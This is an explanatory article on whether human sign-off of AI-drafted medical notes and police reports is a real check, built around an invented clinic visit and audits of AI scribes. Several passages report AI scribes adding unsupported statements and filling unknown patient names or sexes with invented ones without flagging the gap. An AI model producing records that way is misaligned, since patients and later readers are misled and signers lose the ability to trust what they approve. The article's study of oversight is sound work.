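# Human sign-off on AI summaries when the reviewer never saw the full source

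## What a signer can check a summary against

AI systems now draft many records that people used to write themselves, such as medical visit notes and police reports. Software records a conversation, a language model condenses it into a draft, and a person, the signer, approves the draft. This sign-off makes the draft the official record, and the signer is responsible for its contents. The signer usually took part in the conversation, but participants remember only part of what was said, and a signer can approve a draft without opening the recording.

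AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician who reviews AI output as "the final filter". *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) names two conditions for that filter to work: the reviewer has to be competent at reviewing, and the review has to happen. More basic than either, the reviewer needs something to compare the draft with.

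### A visit of fifteen minutes

In an invented but ordinary visit, Dr Amin sees Mr Marsh, who is 61, new to the practice and has had a cough for ten days. He tells her that he felt feverish last night and that penicillin gave him a rash when he was a boy. While taking off his jumper, he adds that his shoulder has never been right since an operation in 2009. She listens to his chest and hears nothing wrong, but moves on to her next question without mentioning it. She thinks he has a virus. She tells him he doesn't need an antibiotic, only rest and paracetamol, two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day.

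A phone on the desk has recorded all this for an AI scribe, software that records a conversation and drafts a note of it. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke. A language model then uses the transcript to write a note under the customary headings, and some products also draw on the patient's existing record. In *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report a wait of about a minute for the draft of a 15-minute visit. The draft is ready before Mr Marsh has left the building, but Dr Amin is already with her next patient and doesn't open it until half past twelve, eleven patients later. She reads it, changes a word or two and clicks to sign. Her signature includes an attestation that she has reviewed the note and stands behind it, though what that commits her to varies with the local rules.

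From then on, other people treat the note as fact. In the United States, a medical coder reads it to assign the codes for an insurance claim, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). In the spring, a doctor at an urgent-care clinic may read it before choosing an antibiotic for Mr Marsh's next infection. Neither reader was in the room, and they may have no other record of the conversation. GAO warns that some tools may keep neither the recording nor the transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as the preferred practice where it is appropriate. Dr Amin may be the last person to see the draft while anyone can still compare it with its source, which is the full conversation or a recording or transcript of it.

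### Four mistakes in the draft

Suppose Dr Amin's draft contains four mistakes, one from each class in a scheme that auditors of AI scribes use. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) applied the scheme after medical residents read scripts of real visits aloud to two commercial products. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used the same four classes for three products that clinics currently buy.

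| Class | What goes wrong | In Mr Marsh's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out something established in the source | Nothing about penicillin or the rash |
| Addition | The draft contains something the source does not support | "Smoking cessation advice given", though nobody mentioned smoking |
| Wrong output | The draft takes up something people did say and gets it wrong | "Paracetamol 500 mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose |
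| Misplaced text | The statement is true but irrelevant, or in the wrong place | The shoulder operation of 2009, under "Reason for visit" |

The halved dose is based on a real consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, in which the clinician specified up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day and the note recorded 500 mg. Additions, often called hallucinations, can be just as mundane. KFF Health News gives the example of a referral to a neurologist, or a follow-up in two weeks, that the doctor may never have mentioned.

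The boundaries between the error classes are unclear. Biro and colleagues define an addition as "inappropriate or irrelevant information", which covers more than unsupported information and overlaps with misplaced text. Fox and colleagues could not classify one case at all. A clinician proposed a thumb spica (a kind of splint), immediately withdrew it and chose a wrist brace, but two products recorded the spica as applied. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so the products had not invented it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in which physicians rated draft notes from their own visits, uses different categories: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. Comparing counts from different audits therefore requires some care.

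### Source, memory and plausibility

Dr Amin can compare the draft with the source, her memory of the visit, or her general sense of what such a note should contain. What she can find depends a good deal on which of these she uses.

She can find all four mistakes using the source, but only if she checks in both directions. Looking for each line of the draft in the transcript will reveal the smoking advice and the halved dose, but not the penicillin, which the draft omits. To find that, she has to go through the transcript and check that the note includes each thing Mr Marsh said. Replaying the recording takes 15 minutes, as long as the visit did. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

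Software also produces the transcript, so a draft can match it perfectly and still be wrong. In a test on orthodontic records that the same review covers, one speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes. A signer would need the audio to catch that error. Transcripts also often garble or omit short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only yes or no. Some parts of a visit, such as Dr Amin's chest examination, make no sound, so the draft omits them and listening to the recording won't reveal the gap. The title finding of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, suggests the same limit, since a camera can only help where people show things they don't say.

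Dr Amin can check the silent examination from memory. She knows that she listened to his chest, and she can type in "chest clear". Biro and colleagues point out that to catch an addition or a wrong output, a clinician has to recognise a problem in the text on the screen, but to catch an omission she has to recall something with no text to prompt her. They add that recall may be harder still after several other patients. The penicillin rash played no part in what Dr Amin decided that morning, so she could easily forget it by half past twelve. The smoking advice is on the screen, but she gives it to many people with coughs and may not be sure that she skipped it this time. When she checks an item against her memory, her answer could be "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and she may not be asked which when she signs.

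After Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City police sergeant, and his dog had searched for a group of suspects for nearly an hour, software wrote his report from his body camera audio in eight seconds. He told the Associated Press (2024) that the report was "100% accurate" and that it included a fact he did not remember hearing, another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car. The detail may well have been right, in which case the draft improved on his memory. But he could not have relied on his memory to judge that detail accurate.

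He could only check whether the summary was plausible. This requires no access to the event, only knowledge of the world and of how such documents usually look, and it catches some errors. Fox and colleagues found a patient's home temperature reading entered as 13.7°C, and a patient whose name was inaudible on the recording written up as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Any attentive clinician could notice either error. In Mr Marsh's draft, the shoulder operation would seem implausible because it is an odd reason to see a doctor about a cough. The smoking advice and the 500 mg of paracetamol would seem plausible, because the advice suits the complaint and people take that dose.

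Whether Dr Amin catches the missing allergy depends on the summary's format. If the template has a heading for allergies, a blank beneath it would look strange and might send Dr Amin back to the transcript. This only works if the software leaves blanks. In the cases of invented identity that Fox and colleagues verified, the products filled in an unknown name or sex with a made-up one and did not flag the gap. Fox and colleagues expect such fluent inventions to be easy to miss, though they did not test this on signing clinicians.

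### Complacency and bias

Having something to compare the draft with helps only if the signer makes the comparison. Researchers who study pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automated systems have two terms for what keeps people from checking, and writers on AI scribes often use them interchangeably.

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially one that is usually right. Dr Amin is complacent if she skims the draft without reading the dose because the last several dozen drafts were fine. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said in Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) that no human being is fully attentive to the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. In his health system, 70% of physicians use a scribe, and there is no technical way to ensure that they read a note before signing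 it.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In this case, Dr Amin reads the incorrect line about smoking and briefly doubts it, but accepts it because she reasons that the software had the recording and she did not. Making her read more slowly might help with complacency, but it does little for someone who treats the draft as evidence about the visit.

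In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied what people do when a decision aid fails for the first time after a long run of correct performance. They treated wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the test of complacency. Dividing errors in AI drafts the same way, with additions and wrong outputs under bias and omissions under complacency, is probably too simple. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work up to that time, concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. The review found complacency where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do in a busy clinic. It found both complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions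 prevented bias. Both works predate AI scribes, so they give reasons to expect problems at sign-off but don't measure how large those problems are.

### Who is doing the reviewing

"Human review" can refer to people in very different positions. Dr Amin is a participant. She was present and can check the summary against the part of the visit she remembers. A police officer who signs a report of an arrest he made is in the same position.

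The sergeant who approves the officer's report was not at the arrest. Robert Dowd, a retired police chief, describes in Dowd (2026) a sergeant waiting at two in the morning for the paperwork that will let the shift end, while the footage uploads. Unless the sergeant opens that footage, they can only judge whether the report is plausible, perhaps helped by long experience of what reports tend to leave out. An experienced supervisor may well notice that a report gives no reason for a search, but without the footage they have no way of noticing that a reason it gives is one nobody stated at the time.

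An auditor who wasn't at the event can use a recording to find what a participant missed, as long as the recording captured it. In an account published by the US Justice Department's COPS Office, one police chief described a department where the officer signs the report, a first-line supervisor looks it over, and monthly audits compare reports with body-camera footage. Of these three checks, only the audit is sure to involve the source, and a monthly audit may come after a prosecutor has already read the report.

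Few reviewers have the recording open, because body cameras produce more video than anyone has time to watch. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI analysis of police video, describes the problem as "footage outgrows review". The best-placed reviewer would be a participant who also has the recording open, since she could check her memory against the audio and supply what the audio lacks. Dr Amin could do this if her clinic's software keeps the recording, and the only obstacle would be the number of patients waiting to see her.

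### Where people now sign such drafts

Medicine has gone furthest in using AI for documentation. In a January 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, 29% of physicians reported using AI scribes or similar voice-based documentation tools, up from 20% the previous April.

The best-known product in policing is Axon's Draft One. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reports that some short-staffed Michigan departments have adopted it to save time on reports. The digital-rights group EFF points out that Draft One uses the body camera's audio but not its video. This is the problem of Dr Amin's silent chest examination on a larger scale, because much of what matters in an arrest is what the officer saw. The software leaves bracketed placeholders where officers can add their observations, but officers can also delete them without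 adding anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes other systems in which officers first type in the relevant facts or answer questions aloud, so their own recollection is recorded in some form before the draft is written. When the software works directly from an uploaded recording, officers contribute what they remember only when they review the draft.

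Social workers use similar tools to write up home visits, and office software produces meeting minutes that are then circulated by somebody who only partly followed the meeting. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people testing AI systems for faults had a tool that drafted their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 reports without changing a word. A draft may have gone unedited because it was good, but one tester said of working this way, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

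When an AI agent works on a task for hours and then writes a summary of what it did, its user is in the sergeant's position. The user was not there for the work, and the log may be too long to read. But software engineers can often run the finished program to see whether it works, and Raka and colleagues note that engineers have been moving from line-by-line review towards checking outcomes in this way. Dr Amin can't run a similar test to find out whether Mr Marsh mentioned penicillin.

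## Four views of whether sign-off is a real check

Dr Amin's reading at half past twelve may be the only check Mr Marsh's note gets. Doctors, civil-liberties groups and researchers disagree about how useful such a check is. Some trust the signer because she was in the room. Others think her signature does little more than determine who gets blamed. Some educators and designers would keep her as the checker but change the conditions she works under. Other researchers want more testing of the software and the notes it produces. These positions overlap, and several of the people below could hold two of them.

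### Trust the person who was there

Armitage (2025), in *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, gives the plainest defence of sign-off. Sun and colleagues had proposed several protections for AI-drafted clinical documents, such as telling patients, keeping transcripts for a set period and settling who is liable for harm. Armitage thinks these are largely unnecessary as long as the clinician reviews, edits and approves the draft. Because that clinician also conducted the visit, she can recognise and correct a draft that buries the most important point or turns a "might" into a "will". She is as responsible for the note as if she had typed it herself.

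Armitage argues that clinics can keep AI-drafted summaries without transcripts because they already keep doctors' own summaries without any record of the conversation. In the same article, he answers worries about transparency by pointing out that clinicians can cross-check a summary against its source. The two claims are compatible if the transcript is kept until the clinician signs, but nobody can repeat the cross-check once the transcript is deleted.

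A participant can also add information that no recording contains. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in late 2024. Fourteen described notes that lacked something nobody had said aloud, which an auditor would not catch by comparing the note with even a perfect transcript. One doctor had discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Both knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and the note left it out. The same doctor told another patient only that a lump needed investigating, and later added to the note that the mass was large, immobile and fixed to the chest.

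Ekstrom (2026), a gastroenterologist in Singapore, argues in *Beyond Time Saved* that an AI-drafted note should be compared with the note a doctor would otherwise have written. Ekstrom cites research that found omissions and inconsistencies in manual notes, and more stigmatising language about patients from minority backgrounds. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by physicians and others drafted by a language model, to bring them up to a common standard. Both kinds needed substantial editing, but the residents made over 20% fewer edits to the model's drafts, even though these were 25% longer.

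### What the time savings amount to

People who trust the participant can also point to the work the drafts save her. Ekstrom reports that physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, and that physicians with burnout report more medical errors. If a scribe leaves Dr Amin less exhausted, her notes and decisions might both improve, even if she reviews the drafts imperfectly.

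The best evidence on time comes from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI*. For two months from November 2024, 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties worked with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with Nabla, or without a scribe. Relative to physicians without a scribe, Nabla users reduced their time in notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users reduced theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Workload scores, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, and measures of burnout improved, but the researchers want larger trials to confirm these secondary findings. Physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, so the averages may understate the effect on the notes that a scribe drafted.

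Larger studies with weaker designs also show savings, mostly modest. Raka and colleagues cite an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, where those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled time. Resident physicians saved 94 minutes. Ekstrom describes a rollout at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, that reportedly saved more than 7,000 physicians nearly 16,000 hours over ten weeks. That is less than 14 minutes per physician per week. Ekstrom also cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, though the results varied a good deal and the studies were generally of low quality.

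Results for other documents are mixed. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial completed by 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital. Those who edited AI drafts took longer over referrals than those who wrote from scratch. They finished discharge summaries about a minute faster, but that difference could be due to chance. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a controlled but non-randomised trial, physicians with AI support improved their efficiency by nearly three times as much as those without it.

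Some of this variation probably depends on how much editing a draft needs. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick, a researcher who studies AI-drafted messages to patients, guesses that the tool offers a substantial benefit only if doctors change less than 30% of a message. If they have to change 75%, he thinks writing it themselves may be quicker.

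All these figures are limited as evidence about sign-off because they don't separate the time doctors save on typing from the time they save by reading less carefully. A doctor who signed every draft unread would look the most efficient.

Armitage's argument depends on clinicians reviewing summaries thoroughly, but he offers no evidence that they do. The hospital-stay study gives some reason to doubt it. Senior physicians rated the edited summaries equal in overall quality but found more confabulations (invented or garbled statements) in those that had started as AI drafts. The difference was about one point on a ten-point scale, and most of the confabulations were minor. Still, if review reliably removed what the model had added, there should have been no difference. Armitage also holds that a summary can misgender a patient only if the source material does, but Fox and colleagues found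 products that made up a patient's sex.

A September 2026 report in Medical Economics on a UK review of AI scribes mentions anecdotes of clinicians who don't recognise their own notes. Armitage's defence also doesn't apply to a police sergeant who approves a report of an arrest that someone else made.

### A signature that settles whom to blame

Critics of human oversight often borrow the title phrase of Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish observed that after accidents involving complex automated systems, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

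One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of its level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the design of the control room and to the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the same clogged pipe.

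Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the plane to pilots who were more used to monitoring systems than to flying by hand. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight software controls. Dr Amin is in a similar position, since software writes most of the note and she answers for all of it.

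In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes faulty tools easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when those tools fail. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

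Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, before the public decides whether to approve it. AI scribes would have trouble passing this test because, according to Raka and colleagues, the published evidence doesn't establish that reviewers are able to catch errors or that they carry out the review.

Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard of the Mayo Clinic make a similar argument about medicine in *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content* (*NEJM AI*). They argue that people have underestimated how much mental work it takes to review a language model's output, and that reviewers tend to choose whatever takes the least effort. According to a post on OncoDaily, they worry that accountability is shifting onto clinicians, and they call for more usable tools and shared responsibility. Clinicians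 make the same complaint more bluntly in the online discussions that *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyses. One wrote that "proofreading is disincentivized in any model which rewards productivity".

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants police departments to bar officers from using AI to draft reports. Stanley (2024) explains why in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. A body-camera recording and an officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. If software writes the report from the recording and the officer approves it, the court has only the recording and a summary of it, though the report may look like independent support. In Stanley's example, an officer searches someone without legal cause, and the microphone picks up a background remark that would have justified the search. The officer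 never heard the remark, but he can find it in the draft and adopt it as his reason.

Stanley also borrows an argument from the law professor Andrew Ferguson, that having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers that the law limits their power, and that approving a ready-made account may not have the same effect. Stanley is not convinced that the drafts save time either, since officers in a randomised trial at one department did not write their reports any faster with AI. He would rather have officers record a spoken account of the incident and let software transcribe and tidy it.

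EFF objects that outsiders can't find out whether officers review the drafts properly. Axon's Draft One asks officers to sign an acknowledgement that they have reviewed the report and edited it to fit their recollection. When they close the window, the original draft disappears. The logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed. An Axon product manager said that the company deliberately doesn't store the draft, to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Under this arrangement a department has proof that the officer signed, but nothing to show what the officer checked. (California has since passed a law that requires agencies to keep the first draft.)

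One could defend sign-off by arguing that blame is useful. Someone has to answer for a medical note, and Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since society can't hold software accountable in the same way. The prospect of blame also gives people a reason to read. Another clinician in the online discussions argued for always proofreading because a hallucination becomes the signer's responsibility as soon as she signs. Physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", so they were evidently reading at least some of their drafts, though their reports don't show how many errors they missed.

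Signers usually have more control than Elish's operators did. The Air France pilots had less than five minutes between the sensors freezing and the crash, whereas Dr Amin can rewrite the draft, delete it or leave it until the evening. She may also know more about her patient than an official knows about a case that an algorithm has scored, so Green's pessimism may not fully apply to her. Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went mainly to the manufacturer, because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. Whether it is fair to blame Dr Amin depends on whether she had a realistic chance of catching the mistake.

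### Give the signer a better chance

Huang and colleagues conclude that scribes shift the work of documentation without removing it. Doctors type less during the visit but do more remembering and verifying afterwards. To make the later work easier, some doctors in the study named findings aloud during the exam or summed up the conversation before the patient left, so that the scribe had something to record. But doctors felt awkward listing things they had not found, and they didn't want to voice a frightening suspicion just to get it into the note.

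Huang and colleagues suggest several ways the software could help more. It could propose topics to cover during the visit and alert the doctor to a serious gap before the patient leaves. It could flag remarks about people other than the patient, such as a comment about a wife's sore leg that ended up in her husband's note. It could also keep more of what people said and rank each fact by importance, so the doctor could start at the top and stop when the note seemed complete. The researchers have not tested any of these ideas.

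Raka and colleagues focus on the reviewer's abilities. They treat reviewing as a four-part clinical skill that medical schools can teach and assess.

| Skill | What the trainee has to do | Proposed exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Find and correct wrong facts, omissions and inventions | Review a draft with planted errors after a simulated visit, with subtler errors as the trainee improves |
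| Clinical reconciliation | Judge whether the note reflects the reasoning and priorities of the visit | Correct a draft that has the facts right but the emphasis or order wrong, and explain the edits in writing |
| Independent generation | Write a sound note without AI | Write regular "AI-off" notes |
| Trust calibration | Decide when to use, edit or override a draft | Work through easy and difficult visits, then compare one's confidence with the errors one really caught |

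Clinical reconciliation covers a problem that a search for factual errors would miss. Every fact in a note on Mr Marsh could be right, and the note could still imply that Dr Amin withheld an antibiotic because of his penicillin rash, when she actually thought he had a virus. Independent generation is included because writing notes is part of how doctors learn to reason about patients. For the same reason, Raka and colleagues want students to learn to write notes before they edit AI drafts.

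Few medical schools teach any of this yet. Raka and colleagues looked at public information from the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding. By May 2026, two had built AI into their core curriculum and two more were running pilots, but Raka and colleagues found no curriculum that dealt explicitly with AI scribes. Police officers may need training too. A Carnegie Mellon researcher's team found that experienced officers missed many planted errors in reports. The officers had never been trained to edit AI-written text, and in a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, the researcher suggests that training might help.

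Signers also need time to review. A June 2026 commentary in Medical Economics raises the question of whether practices schedule time for review or assume that the AI got everything right. It cites UC Davis, a California health system that tracks the percentage of notes its physicians edit and treats it as a warning sign when a physician stops editing altogether.

All this may require more than training can achieve and more time than doctors have. Training did not prevent automation bias in earlier experiments with other automated systems. The exercises that Raka and colleagues propose might work better, because trainees would find out exactly which errors they had missed, but the researchers acknowledge that the framework still needs testing. The average time saving of 13 minutes per eight hours comes to 39 seconds per visit for a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time. Even if a clinic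 set all of it aside for review, that would add little time to each visit's review. A clinic might also prefer to see more patients, and Ekstrom cites a study of five US health systems in which weekly visits rose slightly after they adopted scribes.

The software aids could create new problems. Huang and colleagues recognise that prompts during a visit could distract doctors or make them look less expert to their patients. Listing facts by importance also relies on the software to rank them correctly. If it put Mr Marsh's childhood rash near the bottom of the list, Dr Amin could stop reading before she reached it.

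### Test the software and follow the notes

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, accept that AI scribes reduce the documentation burden, but say that nobody has answered the more urgent question of whether they are safe. To answer it, researchers would need to compare clinical outcomes when doctors use scribes with outcomes when they take notes in other ways. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite one study of AI-drafted assessments before anaesthesia, in which experts rated most drafts positively but judged that about one in six had a negative effect on clinical decisions.

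Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also explain that little safety evidence exists because regulators don't require rigorous safety testing for the many scribes that fall outside the definition of a medical device, and vendors have little commercial reason to publish safety data. They suggest that regulators might require incident reports, monitor products after release and re-evaluate them when the underlying model changes. They do not claim that current scribes are unsafe, and they note that working without scribes has risks too, because tired and overloaded clinicians make mistakes.

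Ekstrom looked at six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real use. Five systematically measured both efficiency and clinician satisfaction. None made a structured comparison of AI-drafted and human-written notes to see whether the notes preserved the patient's story, and none broke down its results by patients' language or demographic group. Ekstrom chose the studies as illustrations and screened them alone, so they may not represent the whole field.

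In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) want researchers to follow errors beyond the signature. Researchers would trace information from the visit to the draft, the signed note and everything that draws on it, and record whether anyone corrected the errors and whether they affected care. Sorin and Klang give the example of a draft that omits a patient's breathlessness. The next clinician doesn't know that the patient mentioned it, and the omission can pass into referrals and other AI tools.

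Police departments are even less able to test these products themselves. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and roughly three quarters have fewer than 25 officers. The Carnegie Mellon researcher therefore wants the Justice Department to assess each product and publish the results, much as a federal standards agency already does for face recognition.

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* makes a more radical suggestion, that the physician might write the note and the model check it. This would keep the doctor's reasoning in the note but lose much of the time that scribes save.

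Evaluation measures only average performance. Suppose testing showed that a product omits a drug allergy in one visit in 500. That would help a clinic decide whether to buy it, but only Dr Amin or someone with the recording could find out whether Mr Marsh's visit was the one in 500. A good test result might even encourage her to skim. Evaluators who compare drafts with recordings will also miss whatever nobody said aloud, like the cancer in Toronto. Sorin and Klang still consider clinician review necessary, although they don't expect it to catch every flaw.

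### Six questions

Much of this disagreement concerns matters of fact. It comes down to six questions:

1. How often are drafts wrong, and can a reader tell from the text alone? If errors are rare or glaring, even a tired signer may be good enough.
2. Do signers notice the errors? Armitage assumes that they generally do, while Ohde and colleagues doubt it.
3. What do signers remember when they read a draft, and does reading it change their memory? Armitage relies on that memory, and Stanley fears that the draft will contaminate it.
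4. What does a signature declare, and who relies on it? The answer determines how much blame a signer takes on and how far an uncorrected error can travel.
5. Do links from a draft to the recording make checking quick enough for an ordinary working day? If so, signers may not need much more time than they have now.
6. What can audits, second models and outside testing catch without the signer's help? The less they can catch, the more depends on Dr Amin at half past twelve.

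## How often the drafts are wrong, and how visibly

Auditors have found mistakes in anywhere from about a third of AI scribes' drafts to nearly all of them. Much of this range arises because auditors count different things and hold drafts to different standards. Estimates of how many mistakes could hurt a patient also vary widely. Dr Amin would spot some kinds of mistake at once, but others leave nothing odd in the text.

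### Audits against a recording

In the summer of 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 102 were simulated visits from British and American collections that other researchers had published. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40, and in 30 of these they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

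Language models did nearly all of the auditing. One model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors, then discarded those it considered unimportant, leaving 5,898. Two models from different developers compared each of these with the full note and transcript, and were instructed to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model decided when they disagreed. After this review, 618 findings remained, about one in ten. They came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several searches could find the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

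Clinicians checked a small sample. A physician on the research team reviewed 21 of the surviving findings, unlabelled and mixed with rejected ones, and upheld 20. A clinician with no other part in the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The two also judged all 13 of the model-rejected candidates they saw to be genuine mistakes, so the true rate may well be higher than 31.3%. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians asked to check a flagged error may tend to agree with the flag.

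The setup probably inflated some of the counts. The products had no patient record, so they had to get names and sexes from the conversation. The rate falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded. The researchers work at Composo, which builds evaluation software, so they have a business interest in showing that notes need evaluating. They have published their prompts and findings, with quotations from the transcripts, but not the notes.

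Human reviewers found mistakes in more of the drafts they examined. In the test by Biro and colleagues, residents read 11 scripts aloud to two products and looked for mistakes in the 44 resulting drafts. They found 127, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 drafts (70%) had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The residents had just read the visits aloud, so they were much better placed to notice an omission than Dr Amin is at half past twelve.

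Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes and graded the notes against a list of key facts for each visit. On average, 26.3% of these facts were missing or wrong, and omissions accounted for about three quarters of the errors. A free scribe had the highest error rate, 46.1%, while the four commercial ones ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%.

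The average note in this test had three errors that the two clinician raters thought could cause moderate to severe harm. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In another case, a doctor treating pneumonia with sepsis said the patient needed immediate admission and named an antibiotic and a dose. The free scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only after confirming an infection. Only 35.8% of the facts were correct in all five scribes' notes, so experience with one product is a poor guide to what another will miss.

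Four of the scribes produced transcripts, which averaged 13.9 consequential errors per visit, but only about a fifth of those errors reached the notes. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model partly compensates for speech recognition errors. A signer who checks a draft against its transcript may therefore find places where the draft is right and the transcript is wrong.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* measured how much an AI scribe misses without a camera, using 100 simulated medication histories that contained 2,160 details. The scribe omitted 10 details with video and 358 with audio alone. The scribe recorded the strength and form of medicines correctly 97% of the time with video and 28% with audio alone, presumably because people hold up a packet without reading out the label.

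### Drafts rated by the doctors who were there

Evidence from real visits comes mostly from the doctors who conducted them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at UC Davis in the summer of 2024, in which 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day, and had no concerns about 68% of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. They also reported that 9.3% included something from the conversation that didn't belong in the note or attributed something to the wrong person.

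The physicians rated how much harm each mistake could cause if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained a mistake in the top two grades, meaning a serious or imminent risk. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. A third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. At this rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day.

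Physicians in the pilot judged the drafts from their own knowledge of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours after it ended. They answered a survey question about whether the draft left out anything they would have included. If Dr Amin had forgotten about the penicillin rash, she would have answered no. The pilot's figures therefore depend on both how often drafts are wrong and how often physicians notice errors when asked to look. The physicians were also early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

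Doctors report far less when nobody asks them about a particular draft. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 50,123 visits at a large US hospital system and found written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never left a comment, while one left 151. The largest group of safety-related comments (18.5%) concerned medication names, doses and instructions. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct a mistake without reporting it. A clinic that judged its scribe by complaints would therefore learn something about the kinds of errors it makes but very little about how many there are.

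### Why the rates disagree

| Audit | Who looked for mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Language models with the transcript, under instructions to reject doubtful cases | At least one mistake in 31.3% of notes |
| Biro and colleagues | Residents who had just read the visit aloud | At least one mistake in 70% of drafts |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders with a list of key facts | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong |
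| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | The physician who conducted the visit | Some concern about 32% of drafts, a serious one about 5.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | Physicians who chose to comment | Written comments on 0.93% of visits |

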